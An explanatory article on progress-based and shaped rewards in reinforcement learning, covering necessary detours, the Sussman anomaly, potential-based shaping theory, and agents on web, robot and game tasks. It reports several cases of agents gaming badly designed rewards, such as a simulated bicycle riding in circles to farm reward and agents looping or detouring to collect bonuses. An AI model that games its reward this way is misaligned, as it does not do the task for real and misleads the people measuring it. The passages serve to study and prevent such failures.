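# Tasks that require temporary regress, and progress-based rewards that penalise it

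## What it means to regress in order to succeed, and how progress is scored

A progress-based reward is a number that a learning program receives during a task for seeming to get closer to finishing it. Engineers use these rewards to train robots, game-playing programs and, increasingly, agents built on large language models, which choose actions on a web page, phone or computer. A program rewarded only at the end of a 200-step task gets very little information about which steps mattered, so rewards along the way can help. But some tasks can look like they are failing partway through, even when they are going well. For example, a mechanic has to take a sound wheel off a car to reach the worn brake behind it. Removing the wheel reduces the number of parts fitted to the car, so a mechanic paid according to that number might leave it on.

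A progress score is any number that represents how close a state or step is to completion, such as the distance left or the number of subgoals met or tests passed. Here, a detour is a stretch of behaviour that leads to success but during which the progress score falls or stays the same. A detour is necessary if every successful route from the current state includes it.

### States, rewards and value

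Progress-based rewards are used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment. The state is the situation at a given moment. An action is something the agent can do in that state, and the policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. After each action, the environment enters a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the aim as finding a policy with the greatest expected sum of rewards.

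The value of a state, V(s), is the reward that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy. Rewards that lie further off usually count for less: a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward one step ahead once, the reward two steps ahead twice, and so on. Q(s, a) is the same expectation for an agent that first takes action a in state s and then returns to its policy. The difference between them is the advantage:

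A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action does better than the policy's average in that state. Many tasks give only an outcome reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without discounting, value is then the chance of success, and advantage is how much a step raises or lowers that chance.

Scoring progress by the chance of success with unlimited time does not penalise wandering. That requires a discount, a penalty for each step or a time limit. In Murphy's example, a short corridor has a reward of 1 at one end. With a discount factor of γ = 1, an agent in the middle has equal value whether it steps towards the reward or away from it, since it can always get there eventually. With γ = 0.9, the shorter route is worth more.

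Outcome rewards are also hard to learn from, because an agent that rarely succeeds rarely receives one. The usual remedy is a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way. In general, this can change which policy is best, but potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one, provably does not.

### A stack of three blocks

The Sussman anomaly is a classic small example of a task with misleading intermediate states. It came out of research on HACKER, a program presented in Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973). HACKER kept a library of problem-solving procedures, wrote a new one when none applied, and improved with practice. In the puzzle, block C starts on block A, and block B stands on the table by itself. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent may move one block at a time, and only a block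 with nothing on top of it.

One possible score gives a state one point for each goal relation it meets, A on B and B on C. The shortest plan puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. The score goes 0, 0, 1, 2, so it never falls, although the first move earns nothing.

An agent that always takes the move with the best next score starts by putting B onto C, because that is the only one of its three possible moves (C to the table, C onto B, B onto C) that earns a point. But A now lies under two blocks, so B has to come off again, which returns the agent to the start with the three-move plan still ahead. If it then follows that plan, the whole run takes five moves and scores 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2. A strictly greedy agent would never finish, because after putting B back on the table it would again choose B onto C for the best next score, and it would keep repeating those two moves.

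Suppose the task starts with B on C and C on A. This state already scores one point, and the only legal move, taking B off C, loses that point. Every successful plan begins with this move, so the drop in score is a necessary detour. The starting state is also a local optimum, because no single move improves the score, although a better state can be reached in more moves.

| Route | Goal relations met | True number of moves left |
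|---|---|---|
| C on A, shortest plan | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| C on A, B onto C first | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| B on C on A, shortest plan | 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |

Planning researchers have formally described when a planner must give up points it has already earned. *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (Koehler and Hoffmann, 2011) defines two kinds of goal order, based on every reachable state in which goal G has just come true and goal H is still false. The order "H before G" is forced if no plan can reach H from any of these states, and reasonable if no plan can reach H from any of them without destroying G at least temporarily. In the blocks task, putting B on C before putting A on B is a reasonable order, because B cannot move while A is on it. *The FF Planning System* (2011) uses this idea to prune its search. If the planner has just put A on B, and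 the rest of the plan would begin by unstacking A, some other goal probably should have come first.

Knowing the right order is not enough, however. The greedy agent correctly put B on C first, but it did so while C still stood on A. Whether a detour is necessary depends on the state, so a rule about pairs of goals can miss it. Koehler and Hoffmann also proved that deciding whether either ordering holds is PSPACE-hard, in general as hard as the planning problem itself. It would therefore be surprising if an easily computed progress score could be used to identify, across all tasks, which points an agent will have to give back.

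### Four kinds of detour, and wandering

The blocks example shows a detour that undoes finished work. Such a detour can be necessary from one state but avoidable from an earlier one. The agent that took the quick point must give it back, but it didn't have to take it. An aimless agent also takes towers apart, but a useful removal makes a later step possible. Lifting B frees C, and moving C frees A, but putting B straight back blocks C again.

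On other detours, the agent gets something the task requires without undoing finished work. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that wants to post a comment and must first leave the page to log in. The detour is unavoidable if the site requires a login and the agent has no active session. Afterwards the agent returns to the same page, perhaps with the same text on the screen. A crude detector of repeated pages would report a loop, even though the state is different because the agent can now post.

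Going round an obstacle belongs with fetching, because the agent gains access. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games, in which running right earned reward and running left lost it. The paper traces a successful path through one level, Labyrinth Zone, Act 2, where the player has to go a long way back to the left before going right again. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get back to the earlier best position. At the benchmark's rate of about fifteen timesteps a second, that is about 300 to 450 timesteps with no net gain in reward.

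A failed trial may still provide information. An agent looking for a mug opens a cupboard and finds plates. It has met no more of its goals, but it has one fewer cupboard to search. Any sensible search policy will produce failed trials because no agent can plan on being lucky, even though a lucky agent would hardly ever need them. The corresponding form of wandering is to open the same cupboard again. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this distinction by penalising actions that yield no new informative observation, so the agent is penalised for reopening the cupboard but not for opening it the first time.

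The remaining kind of regress is recovery from a mistake. Xi and colleagues describe a web agent that clicks the wrong button, lands on a new page and uses the back button to return. This is the simplest form of backtracking, which means returning to an earlier state or line of reasoning to try another way. The agent could have avoided the mistake, but once it is on the wrong page, going back may be the only way to continue. An agent that goes back and clicks the same button again is wandering. Recovery lowers the score when the mistake had raised it, as putting B onto C did. If the mistake lowered the score, going back raises it again.

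Descriptions of wandering often fit useful detours as well. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, examined the failures of a GPT-4-based planner on a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In one run the planner failed on 6 of 24 problems. All six failures included moves that led away from a subgoal or brought it no closer, and five included a return to a state already visited. Both are fair signs of wandering in the Tower of Hanoi, where the whole state is visible and the planner can learn nothing new by returning to it. But the same two descriptions would also fit a web agent that logs in or uses the back button as a useful step in its task. A repeated state is good evidence of waste only if the description of the state is complete, including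 what the agent has learned so far.

Timing also makes progress harder to judge. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that waiting, searching and careful alignment can all produce a long plateau, and that a progress model must distinguish slow but useful work from no progress at all. The two may look the same while the plateau lasts.

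### Regress exists only relative to a score

The right-hand column of the blocks table falls by one with every move in both shortest plans, including the plan in which the goal count drops. The same is true of any task without randomness. Let d(s) be the smallest number of moves from state s to the goal. A shortest route from s takes d(s) moves. After the first move, d(s) − 1 remain, and no shorter way can exist, or the original route would not have been shortest. So the true number of moves left never rises along a shortest route. Murphy sets up shortest-path problems with a reward of −1 for each step. Without discounting, the best attainable value of a state s is then −d(s).

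By this measure, lifting B off C is progress. Putting B on C is the regressive move, because it increases the number of moves left from 3 to 4, even though it gains a point. A necessary move therefore looks like a detour when a convenient score disagrees with the true distance, and a different score can remove the detour without changing the task.

An obvious solution is to score progress by the true distance to the goal, which people do when the task is small enough. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) trains agents on several text-based tasks and does this for one of them, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It finds the exact distance with a breadth-first search, which works outwards from a position one move at a time until it reaches the goal. A line of play that ends in a deadlock counts as no progress. But for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the paper uses the fraction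 of goal conditions satisfied, which is the kind of count that misleads in the blocks puzzle. Mondal and colleagues instead prompted a language model to estimate the minimum number of steps left. In their failed runs, this evaluator sometimes passed over the action that made progress, so an estimated distance can bring back the regress that the true distance would have removed.

Hidden information can also cause a good decision to be scored as a loss. Suppose that a key is in the drawer beside the agent with probability 0.9, and otherwise in a building twenty steps away. Opening the drawer takes one step, so an agent that tries it first can expect to take 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3 steps in all. If the drawer is empty, the expected number of steps left rises to 20, even though the agent was right to try the drawer first. A score that compares the estimates before and after the step records a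 loss of 17. An advantage averages over both outcomes, so it does not penalise the decision when the drawer happens to be empty.

### Six ways of scoring progress

The reward for a detour depends as much on the method of converting the score to reward as on the score itself. The table shows the reward each method would give for the four moves of the solution that starts from B on C on A, where the goal count runs 1, 0, 0, 1, 2.

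| Method | Pays for | Reward for the four moves |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness at each step | the score of the state reached | 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| Change in closeness | new score minus old score | −1, 0, 1, 1 |
| Gains only | rises; falls cost nothing | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Running record | beating the best score so far in the episode | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Correctness of a step | a judge's verdict on each move | 1, 1, 1, 1 from a judge who sees the plan |
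| Changed chance of success | the advantage of the move | ½, 0, 0, 0 for an agent that lifts B half the time, otherwise gives up, and makes no later mistakes |

The most direct method is to reward the agent at each step for how close it is to the goal. Zhang and colleagues found that progress models in robotics most often output a single number per state or clip. Used as a reward, such a number makes solving the puzzle worth less than waiting, unless finishing brings a bonus. The four moves above earn 3 points in total, while an agent that leaves B on C on A and waits for four steps earns 4.

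An agent rewarded for changes in its closeness to a goal, rather than for closeness itself, gets nothing for standing still. *Pushing it out of the Way* (2021), on robots that navigate through cluttered rooms, rewards the agent for each decrease in walking distance to the target and penalises it equally for each increase. Rewards and penalties over a round trip sum to zero, so the agent gains nothing by looping, and a successful detour recovers the reward lost by moving away. But the penalty comes first, so an agent that heavily discounts future rewards, or has never reached the later reward, may not complete the detour. The reward in that work also included a term that encouraged the agent to move obstacles blocking its way.

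Gains-only scoring gives the same points for progress but deducts none for setbacks. An agent can then take the detour without losing points, but it can also earn a point on every second move forever by repeatedly lifting B off C and putting it back.

A running-record reward closes that loophole by rewarding the agent only when it gets closer than it has been before in the episode. *ProcTHOR* (2022), which trains agents to find objects in computer-generated houses, defines the reward as max(0, min Δ₀:ₜ₋₁ − Δₜ), where Δₜ is the current distance to the nearest target and min Δ₀:ₜ₋₁ is the smallest distance at any earlier step. Nichol and colleagues used the same approach for Sonic, rewarding the agent only for moving further right than it had before, and reported a sizable gain in performance. They cautioned that this reward no longer penalises going back but doesn't indicate when or how to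 do so, a limitation that applies to every reward of this type. During those 300 to 450 timesteps in Labyrinth Zone, the agent receives no reward, whether it is on the right path or running in circles.

The practice of judging steps by correctness comes from work on mathematical reasoning, where a line of a proof is either valid or not. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution or of an agent's run, often from labels that mark steps as right or wrong. Under first-error labelling, steps count as correct up to the first mistake, and all later steps are marked wrong or left out of the data. In the five-move run through the Sussman anomaly, the first move is a mistake. The next four are the best available, but they would all be marked wrong or left out. Xi and colleagues object more generally that actions in agent tasks have no clear-cut correctness, since a poor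 click may take only one press of the back button to undo.

A judge can use finer grades. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on an agent that operates mobile phones, has a language model rate each action +1 if it is necessary, 0 if it is harmless but useless, and −1 if it pushes the task off course. Because the judge reads the entire run, it can in principle recognise afterwards that a login was necessary. A failed but informative trial is harder to place on this scale. The reward for the whole run is the average of two fractions, the share of necessary subgoals reached and the number of necessary subgoals divided by the number of steps taken. The second fraction is meant to discourage long detours, but as published it can leave a completed run scoring no higher than one that stops early. With four necessary subgoals, a run that reaches all of them in sixteen steps earns 0.625, the same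 as a run that stops after four steps with one subgoal reached.

The change in the chance of success measures only whether a move has made the agent more likely to finish, and it can contradict the goal count. Suppose an agent starts from the Sussman position with a limit of four moves. It first moves C to the table half the time and B onto C the other half, then plays perfectly. Its chance of success is ½. Moving C to the table gains no points but raises that chance to 1, an advantage of +½. Moving B onto C scores but lowers the chance to 0, an advantage of −½, because finishing would then take five moves in total. With no limit on moves, both advantages are zero, so the measure does not detect the wasted moves.

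Estimating these chances normally takes many trial runs or a separately trained model. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) derives a step score of this type without step labels, using two versions of the same language model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. However it is estimated, an advantage depends on the agent's policy. If an agent never gets back to the comment box after logging in, logging in does not change its chance of success, so this necessary step scores zero.

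## Theory: when a reward for progress changes the best course of action

Adding a progress reward to a task gives the agent a different task, and the best policy for the new task may be useless for the original one. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not penalising it for driving away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

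Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions, where the agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the agent also gets 3 points for each step towards the goal. A forward step now gains 2 points and a backward step still loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1. With unlimited time, an agent can earn more by repeating this than by reaching the goal. Deducting 3 points for each step away from the goal fixes this, because going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did without the progress reward.

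The deduction applies to every retreat, including a useful one. An agent that turns back to fetch a key loses reward on each step of the retreat, but it regains the same amount on the way back and can then open the door and collect the reward for finishing.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. Let Φ (phi), called the potential, be any function that gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary task reward plus a shaping reward:

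F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the task's discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are best with or without F. This holds even if the potential is random or gives higher values to worse states.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

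The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. So do the two terms in Φ(s₂), and those for every later state except the last. After T steps the whole sum has collapsed, or telescoped, to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task continues forever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term for the last state shrinks to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to the work done against gravity between two points, which depends on their heights and not on the path between them.

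Klassen's slides also give the result for single actions. For any policy, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both the expected future reward of action a in state s, Q(s, a), and the value of the state, V(s), so the advantage, Q − V, is unchanged. The first step of a necessary detour may earn an immediate penalty, but its advantage is the same as under the outcome reward alone. This only helps an agent whose value estimates include the rewards that come after the detour.

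### A route that begins by moving away

Suppose an agent is two metres from its goal in a straight line, with a wall in between. The only successful route takes eight one-metre steps, along which the agent's straight-line distance from the goal is 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0 metres. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, and the task gives no other reward. A second policy takes one step to the wall, one metre from the goal, and waits there for the remaining seven steps. The table gives each policy's total undiscounted reward over the eight steps.

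| Reward | Taking the detour | Waiting at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 10 | 0 |
| Outcome plus change in distance | 12 | 1 |
| Outcome minus the distance at every step | −12 | −8 |
| Outcome plus gains only | 15 | 1 |
| Outcome plus running record | 12 | 1 |
| Worst single step, by change in distance | −1 | 0 |

Rewarding the agent for each reduction in its distance to the goal, and penalising each increase, is potential-based shaping with Φ equal to minus the distance. The agent loses 3 while moving away from the goal and gains 5 while moving towards it, for a net shaping reward of 2. With the 10 it receives for success, its total is 12.

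Subtracting the distance itself at every step reverses the result. The distances of the eight states on the detour add up to 22, while waiting for eight steps loses only 8. The reward for success would have to exceed 14 for the detour to score higher, and a longer detour would need a larger reward. Engineers can therefore make this kind of reward fail just by choosing the wrong scale. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which compared the two forms on a simulated humanoid robot, found the potential-based form only marginally faster to train but more robust to changes in scale.

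Under gains-only scoring, the best policy is to put off finishing for as long as the time limit allows, as in the bicycle example. This scoring appears to suit the detour best, since it rewards all five metres of the return and ignores the three metres of retreat. But if the time limit allows ten steps instead of eight, the agent can earn 16 by stepping up to the wall and back before it sets out, and each further pair of spare steps adds another point.

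A running record gives a reward of 0 for each of the first six steps of the detour and 1 for each of the last two. This reward depends on the agent's history as well as on the two states, but the best distance so far can be counted as part of the state. If the potential is minus that distance and there is no discounting, the reward is exactly the change in potential, so the theorem applies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the theory, also treats fixed potentials over an enlarged state as ordinary cases of the original theorem.

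The last row covers evaluators that judge a run by its lowest-scoring step. This makes sense for a proof, because one invalid line makes the whole proof invalid. In this task, the worst step of the detour loses a metre and the worst step of waiting loses nothing, so waiting scores higher. Raising the reward for success would not help, because the final step is never the worst one.

Discounting makes the exact form of F important. With γ = 0.7, an unusually heavy discount, and the outcome reward alone, the detour is worth 0.82 and waiting is worth 0, so the detour is still best. If the plain change in distance is added as a reward, the early losses count nearly in full while the later gains shrink, and the detour is worth −0.42 against 1 for waiting. If the added reward is instead γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the detour is worth 2.82 and waiting forever is worth 2, which restores the original gap of 0.82.

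This correction is easy to leave out. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the reward functions that language models wrote did not enforce it and could include penalties for stagnation, so the theorem did not cover them. The paper also warns about two common substitutes. A bonus given once for each milestone cannot be collected repeatedly, but it can still change which route the agent prefers. A bonus given at every step can make longer runs more attractive.

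### What "necessary" means in the theorem

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from positive linear rescaling of the reward, any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made", according to their abstract. So for any added reward that lacks the potential form, there is some environment and task reward for which it changes the best policy. The added reward may still be harmless in a particular task.

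For example, an engineer might penalise the agent by 1 each time it walks into a wall. This is not potential-based shaping, which without discounting gives zero for any move that leaves the state unchanged. The penalty doesn't change the best route in the eight-step task, because that route never touches the wall. But in another building, the only way through might be a jammed door that opens after a dozen pushes. The penalties for pushing it would total more than the reward of 10 for success, so the agent would do better to leave the door shut.

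The original proof of the converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, not even which moves are possible. Jenner and colleagues proved that the potential form remains the only safe addition even when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible. Their result requires that, if two next states are possible from the same state, different actions can lead to them. In one of their examples, the designer of a grid task knows that the agent cannot teleport but not where the walls are. An engineer who cannot tell in advance whether a task requires a detour is in much the same position, since the walls determine whether the agent needs one.

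Someone who fully knows a single environment can safely use a wider range of rewards than the potential form allows. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that every non-trivial environment has safe rewards outside that form. Their condition is that the best actions must remain equally good and every other action must remain worse. In the eight-step task, the penalty for hitting walls meets this condition.

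Forbes and colleagues built the ADOPS method on this condition. It compares the agent's estimates of future task reward and future added reward. When the added reward would make the wrong action look best, ADOPS adjusts it just enough to prevent that. The ideal version uses the true values of the best policy, but a working system has only learned estimates. Bahrpeyma notes that the method's guarantee also assumes that training settles on stable policies. An agent that has never completed the detour has no experience to base an estimate of the detour's value on, so this kind of correction may not help early in training.

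### Where the episode ends

In a task that ends, the telescoped sum keeps the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on the state in which the agent stops and can therefore change the best policy. Suppose the eight-step route crosses a bridge at its far point, five metres from the goal. The bridge holds one time in five, and the agent then reaches the goal. Otherwise the bridge collapses and the episode ends there. With the outcome reward alone, trying the bridge earns 2 on average and waiting at the wall earns 0.

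When the change in distance is added to the reward, a successful run earns 12 and a run that ends at the bridge earns −3. An attempt is then worth 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0 on average, while waiting earns 1, so the agent should no longer try. With a running record instead, a failed attempt loses nothing and an attempt is worth 2.4 on average, so the agent should still try. But if the bridge held less than one time in twelve, waiting would earn more than trying even with a running record.

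The remedy, which Grześ worked out in 2017, is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode ends. Bahrpeyma builds on that result, as do Müller and Kudenko (2025) in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Müller and Kudenko also apply it to episodes cut off by a time limit. When the bridge collapses, the potential now moves from −5 to 0 and the agent receives 5. If time runs out at the wall, it receives 1. These rewards cancel what the agent gained or lost on the way there. Every run now collects a shaping total of 2, so the bridge is worth 4 and waiting is worth 2. Bahrpeyma adds that when the potential comes from a trained model, engineers must set it to zero explicitly in these states, because training may not do so.

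A reward of 5 at a collapsed bridge can still mislead a learner that has not yet found the goal. Müller and Kudenko derived limits on the potential that prevent this at the start of training. The limits are meant to ensure that reaching the goal raises the learner's estimate and ending anywhere else lowers it. If the task gives a reward of 10 for success and none for anything else, and the learner's estimates start at zero, then Φ must lie between 0 and 10 in every state where the episode continues. Setting Φ to minus the distance breaks this rule, but in the eight-step task, setting it to 6 minus the distance satisfies it.

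### Scores that change, depend on the action or include knowledge

A progress score often comes from a model that is itself still learning, so the same state may score 0.4 today and 0.7 tomorrow. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012. As Bahrpeyma sets out their result, the shaping reward becomes

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where Φₜ is the version of the potential in use at step t. The agent is paid for arriving in a state and charged for leaving it by the same version, so the terms still cancel. If the system instead paid for arrival at 0.4 and charged for departure at 0.7, the agent would lose 0.3 for no reason connected with the task.

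This kind of mismatch can arise when a learner stores past steps and trains on them again later. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the learner recomputes only the arrival score with the latest model and keeps the old departure score, the scores no longer cancel. Recomputing both temporarily restores the potential form, but the reward then changes with every update, and the theorem does not establish that the learner's estimates will converge.

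Potentials that depend on the action need another correction. Suppose two actions in some state are worth 10 and 8, and their potentials are 5 and 1. After shaping, the learner's estimates are 10 − 5 = 5 and 8 − 1 = 7, so the worse action looks better. If the learner adds the potentials back before choosing, the actions return to the right order. Researchers have made mistakes with such potentials. Forbes and colleagues recount that Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for turning any reward into a potential that depends on state, action and time, and that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the method can change the best policy.

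A potential may also depend on what the agent has learned, which matters for detours that only gather information. If a search finds an empty drawer, the trip doesn't count as progress under a potential based on physical distance. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 result by Lidayan and colleagues in which the potential depends on the agent's whole history of observations, so ruling out a drawer can count as progress. For systems that learn how to learn across many related tasks, they proved that the best learning algorithm is guaranteed to remain the best if and only if the added reward is potential-based, with the potential defined over this history.

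### Clipping

Many training systems limit, or clip, rewards to a fixed range to keep learning stable. Clipping comes after shaping, so it can stop the gains and losses around a loop from cancelling. If the system replaces every negative reward with zero, the agent is rewarded for moving closer to the goal but not penalised for moving away, so it can again collect reward by going in loops.

Clipping rewards to a symmetric range such as −1 to +1 is also unsafe when progress is uneven. For example, a slide might carry the agent five metres away from the goal in one step, and a ladder might bring it back one metre at a time. The slide's reward should be −5 but is clipped to −1, while the five steps up the ladder still give +1 each, so the agent gains 4 on every round trip. If the agent instead climbed away slowly and slid back towards the goal, it would lose 4 on every round trip, so a necessary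 detour of this shape would leave it with a net loss. Clipping also reduces a success reward of 10 to 1, which might no longer outweigh that loss.

### A learner can still miss the best policy

The discussion so far concerns which policy is best once all the rewards are counted, but a learner has to find that policy, and it starts without knowing what lies beyond the detour. Suppose a learner compares plans in the eight-step task by looking three steps ahead. When the change in distance is rewarded, the detour totals −3 and the wall +1. Over six steps the totals are 0 and 1, and over seven they are equal. The detour comes out ahead only when the learner looks eight steps ahead, by 12 to 1.

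With the outcome reward alone, the learner would also need to look eight steps ahead. If it looked less far ahead, it would calculate a reward of zero for both plans and choose between them at random, whereas the distance reward makes it choose the wall every time. An added reward can therefore make the best policy harder to find even when it doesn't change which policy is best.

An equivalence that Wiewiora proved in 2003 helps to explain this. It applies to learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action, and choose actions only by comparing those estimates. With potential-based shaping and estimates that start at zero, such a learner behaves exactly like one without shaping whose estimates start at Φ(s). The potential therefore acts as a first guess at how good each state is. If the potential is based on straight-line distance, the learner starts with the guess that the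 wall is the most promising place to stand, and has to unlearn it from experience.

Adding the same constant to the potential Φ in every state where the episode continues does not change which policy is best, but it can determine whether a learner ever leaves the wall. With γ = 0.9 and Φ equal to minus the distance, each step of waiting at the wall gives a reward of 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.1. If the learner's estimates start at zero, its estimate for waiting rises above zero, and it keeps waiting unless it makes a random move. If Φ is instead 6 minus the distance, each step of waiting gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. The estimate for waiting then falls below zero, so untried actions, still estimated at zero, look better.

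Müller and Kudenko analysed shifts of this kind and the learner's starting estimates in detail. In one test, the agent had to cross an open 25-by-25 grid, guided by the best possible potential, the true value of each state. The agent quickly found short routes when its estimates started at zero, but it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps when they started at −1 or 1.

Discounting adds a distortion that grows with the size of the potential. Suppose Φ is the number of tests a program passes and γ is 0.99. Going from 150 passing tests to 151 earns 0.99 × 151 − 150 = −0.51, so progress is penalised. If Φ is instead minus the distance to the goal, moving away from the goal is rewarded, and a step from distance 150 to 151 earns +0.51. The total over a whole run is still correct, but a learner that relies on immediate rewards gets the wrong sign on these steps. Müller and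 Kudenko showed that potentials on a continuous scale cannot avoid this entirely, because some changes are always too small to outweigh the discount.

### What subgoals do to a greedy policy

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, measured how much computation a learner needs before its greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest current estimate, reaches the goal. They studied value iteration, which starts with every state's value at zero and repeatedly recalculates each value from those of neighbouring states. Each round spreads the effect of a reward back by one step. In their example, a small grid with walls, the goal is eight steps from the start. With a reward only at the goal, eight rounds guarantee that the greedy policy finds the shortest route.

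They then added rewards at two subgoals that the agent had to pass in a fixed order and could visit only once per episode. The number of rounds dropped to three, which is the longest gap between one reward and the next. Suppose the far point of the eight-step detour holds a key that the agent needs. A reward for picking it up splits the route into legs of three and five steps, so five rounds would be enough. If the change-in-distance reward stays, the reward for the key must be more than 4 before a learner looking three steps ahead prefers the key to the wall.

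Ng and colleagues had already shown how to build subgoals into a potential. In one of their test tasks, as Klassen describes it, an agent on a grid had to collect four flags in order and then go to a final square. The potential depended on the number of flags collected, so walking away from the final square to reach the next flag did not lower the potential. In both approaches, the designer has to know which detours the task needs.

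The results of Zhai and colleagues depend on the agent being unable to collect a subgoal twice. In a small game of Pacman, they gave the agent 10 for winning and −10 for losing, and varied the other rewards. After 1,000 training episodes, the agent won 0.6% of games with no other reward and 93.6% with an extra 10 for each food pellet, which disappears when eaten. When the agent instead received 1 per pellet and 1 for each step survived, it became good at dodging the ghost but poor at eating, and won 2.5%. After 2,500 episodes, it won 12.9% with these added rewards and 96.0% without them.

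Rewards for subgoals may lead an agent on unnecessary detours even if it can collect each reward only once. Zhai and colleagues built a grid with three routes to the goal, each blocked by locked doors, and gave the agent a reward of 2 for every key it picked up and every door it opened. The shortest route took 12 steps. When the reward for reaching the goal was 10, the agent settled on a 24-step route that passed more keys and doors. When that reward was 1,000, the agent took 12.2 steps on average. The 24-step route still reached the goal, but half of its steps served only to collect bonuses.

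They also gave an example with a penalty on the only path to the goal. With a goal worth 10 and γ = 0.9, the path was still worth taking when the penalty was 1, but not when it was 10. A fixed penalty like this is never offset later. Potential-based shaping may also subtract 10 when the agent enters a bad-looking state, but it adds the 10 back, apart from the effect of discounting, when the agent leaves.

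### How far the theory reaches

Bahrpeyma divides the theory of shaping into two questions: whether a solution to the shaped task also solves the original, and whether the shaped task is easier to learn. Researchers have good answers to the first under stated conditions, but only partial answers to the second. One partial answer comes from Laud and DeJong (2003), who defined the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and a reward that gives useful information about it. They showed that a short horizon can make learning much faster. In the eight-step task, the distance reward arrives immediately after every action, but it is misleading for the first three steps, so the reward horizon remains long.

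Recent experiments support treating the two questions separately. Forbes and colleagues tested several forms of shaping on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. One earlier method subtracted all the bonuses at the end of each episode, another subtracted them after a delay, and a third faded them out during training. All three preserve the best policy in theory, but none did better than the plain bonus, which lacks that guarantee. ADOPS did outperform the plain bonus. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), which studies navigation with a limited view, draws the same distinction and notes that in some mazes a reward based on distance leads agents into local optima.

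Ng and colleagues suggested that V*, the true value of each state under the best policy, is an especially good potential. With γ = 0.9, the start of the eight-step task is worth 4.78, the first state on the detour is worth 5.31, and the spot by the wall is worth 4.30, because the agent would have to walk back from it. Shaping with these values gives 0 for the correct first step and −0.91 for the step to the wall, so a learner looking one step ahead would choose correctly. But calculating V* requires solving the task first, so in practice engineers have to approximate it.

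*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) applies this ideal to rewarding steps in computer-checked proofs. The potential rises while the proof is free of errors, collapses at the first error and stays flat afterwards. Because the true values are not available, the paper claims no formal guarantee and uses the ideal only to suggest how a good step reward should behave. Staying flat makes sense if the proof is submitted without revision, because nothing after the error can rescue it. But an agent that can go back and repair its mistake still has some chance of success, and the true value would rise again as it made the repair.

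## Experiments in mazes and in evolutionary search

A reward can score the right policy highest and still lead a learner away from it. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tested this in small simulated worlds where the agent's only guidance was its distance from the goal.

The simplest task is a warped circular track. The agent takes five steps along it and is rewarded only for where it stops. It earns 1 for stopping at the goal, and anywhere else it receives a penalty equal to the straight-line distance to the goal. One part of the track passes close to the goal, but an agent there has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. During training, the agent's stopping points gathered at that spot and stayed there.

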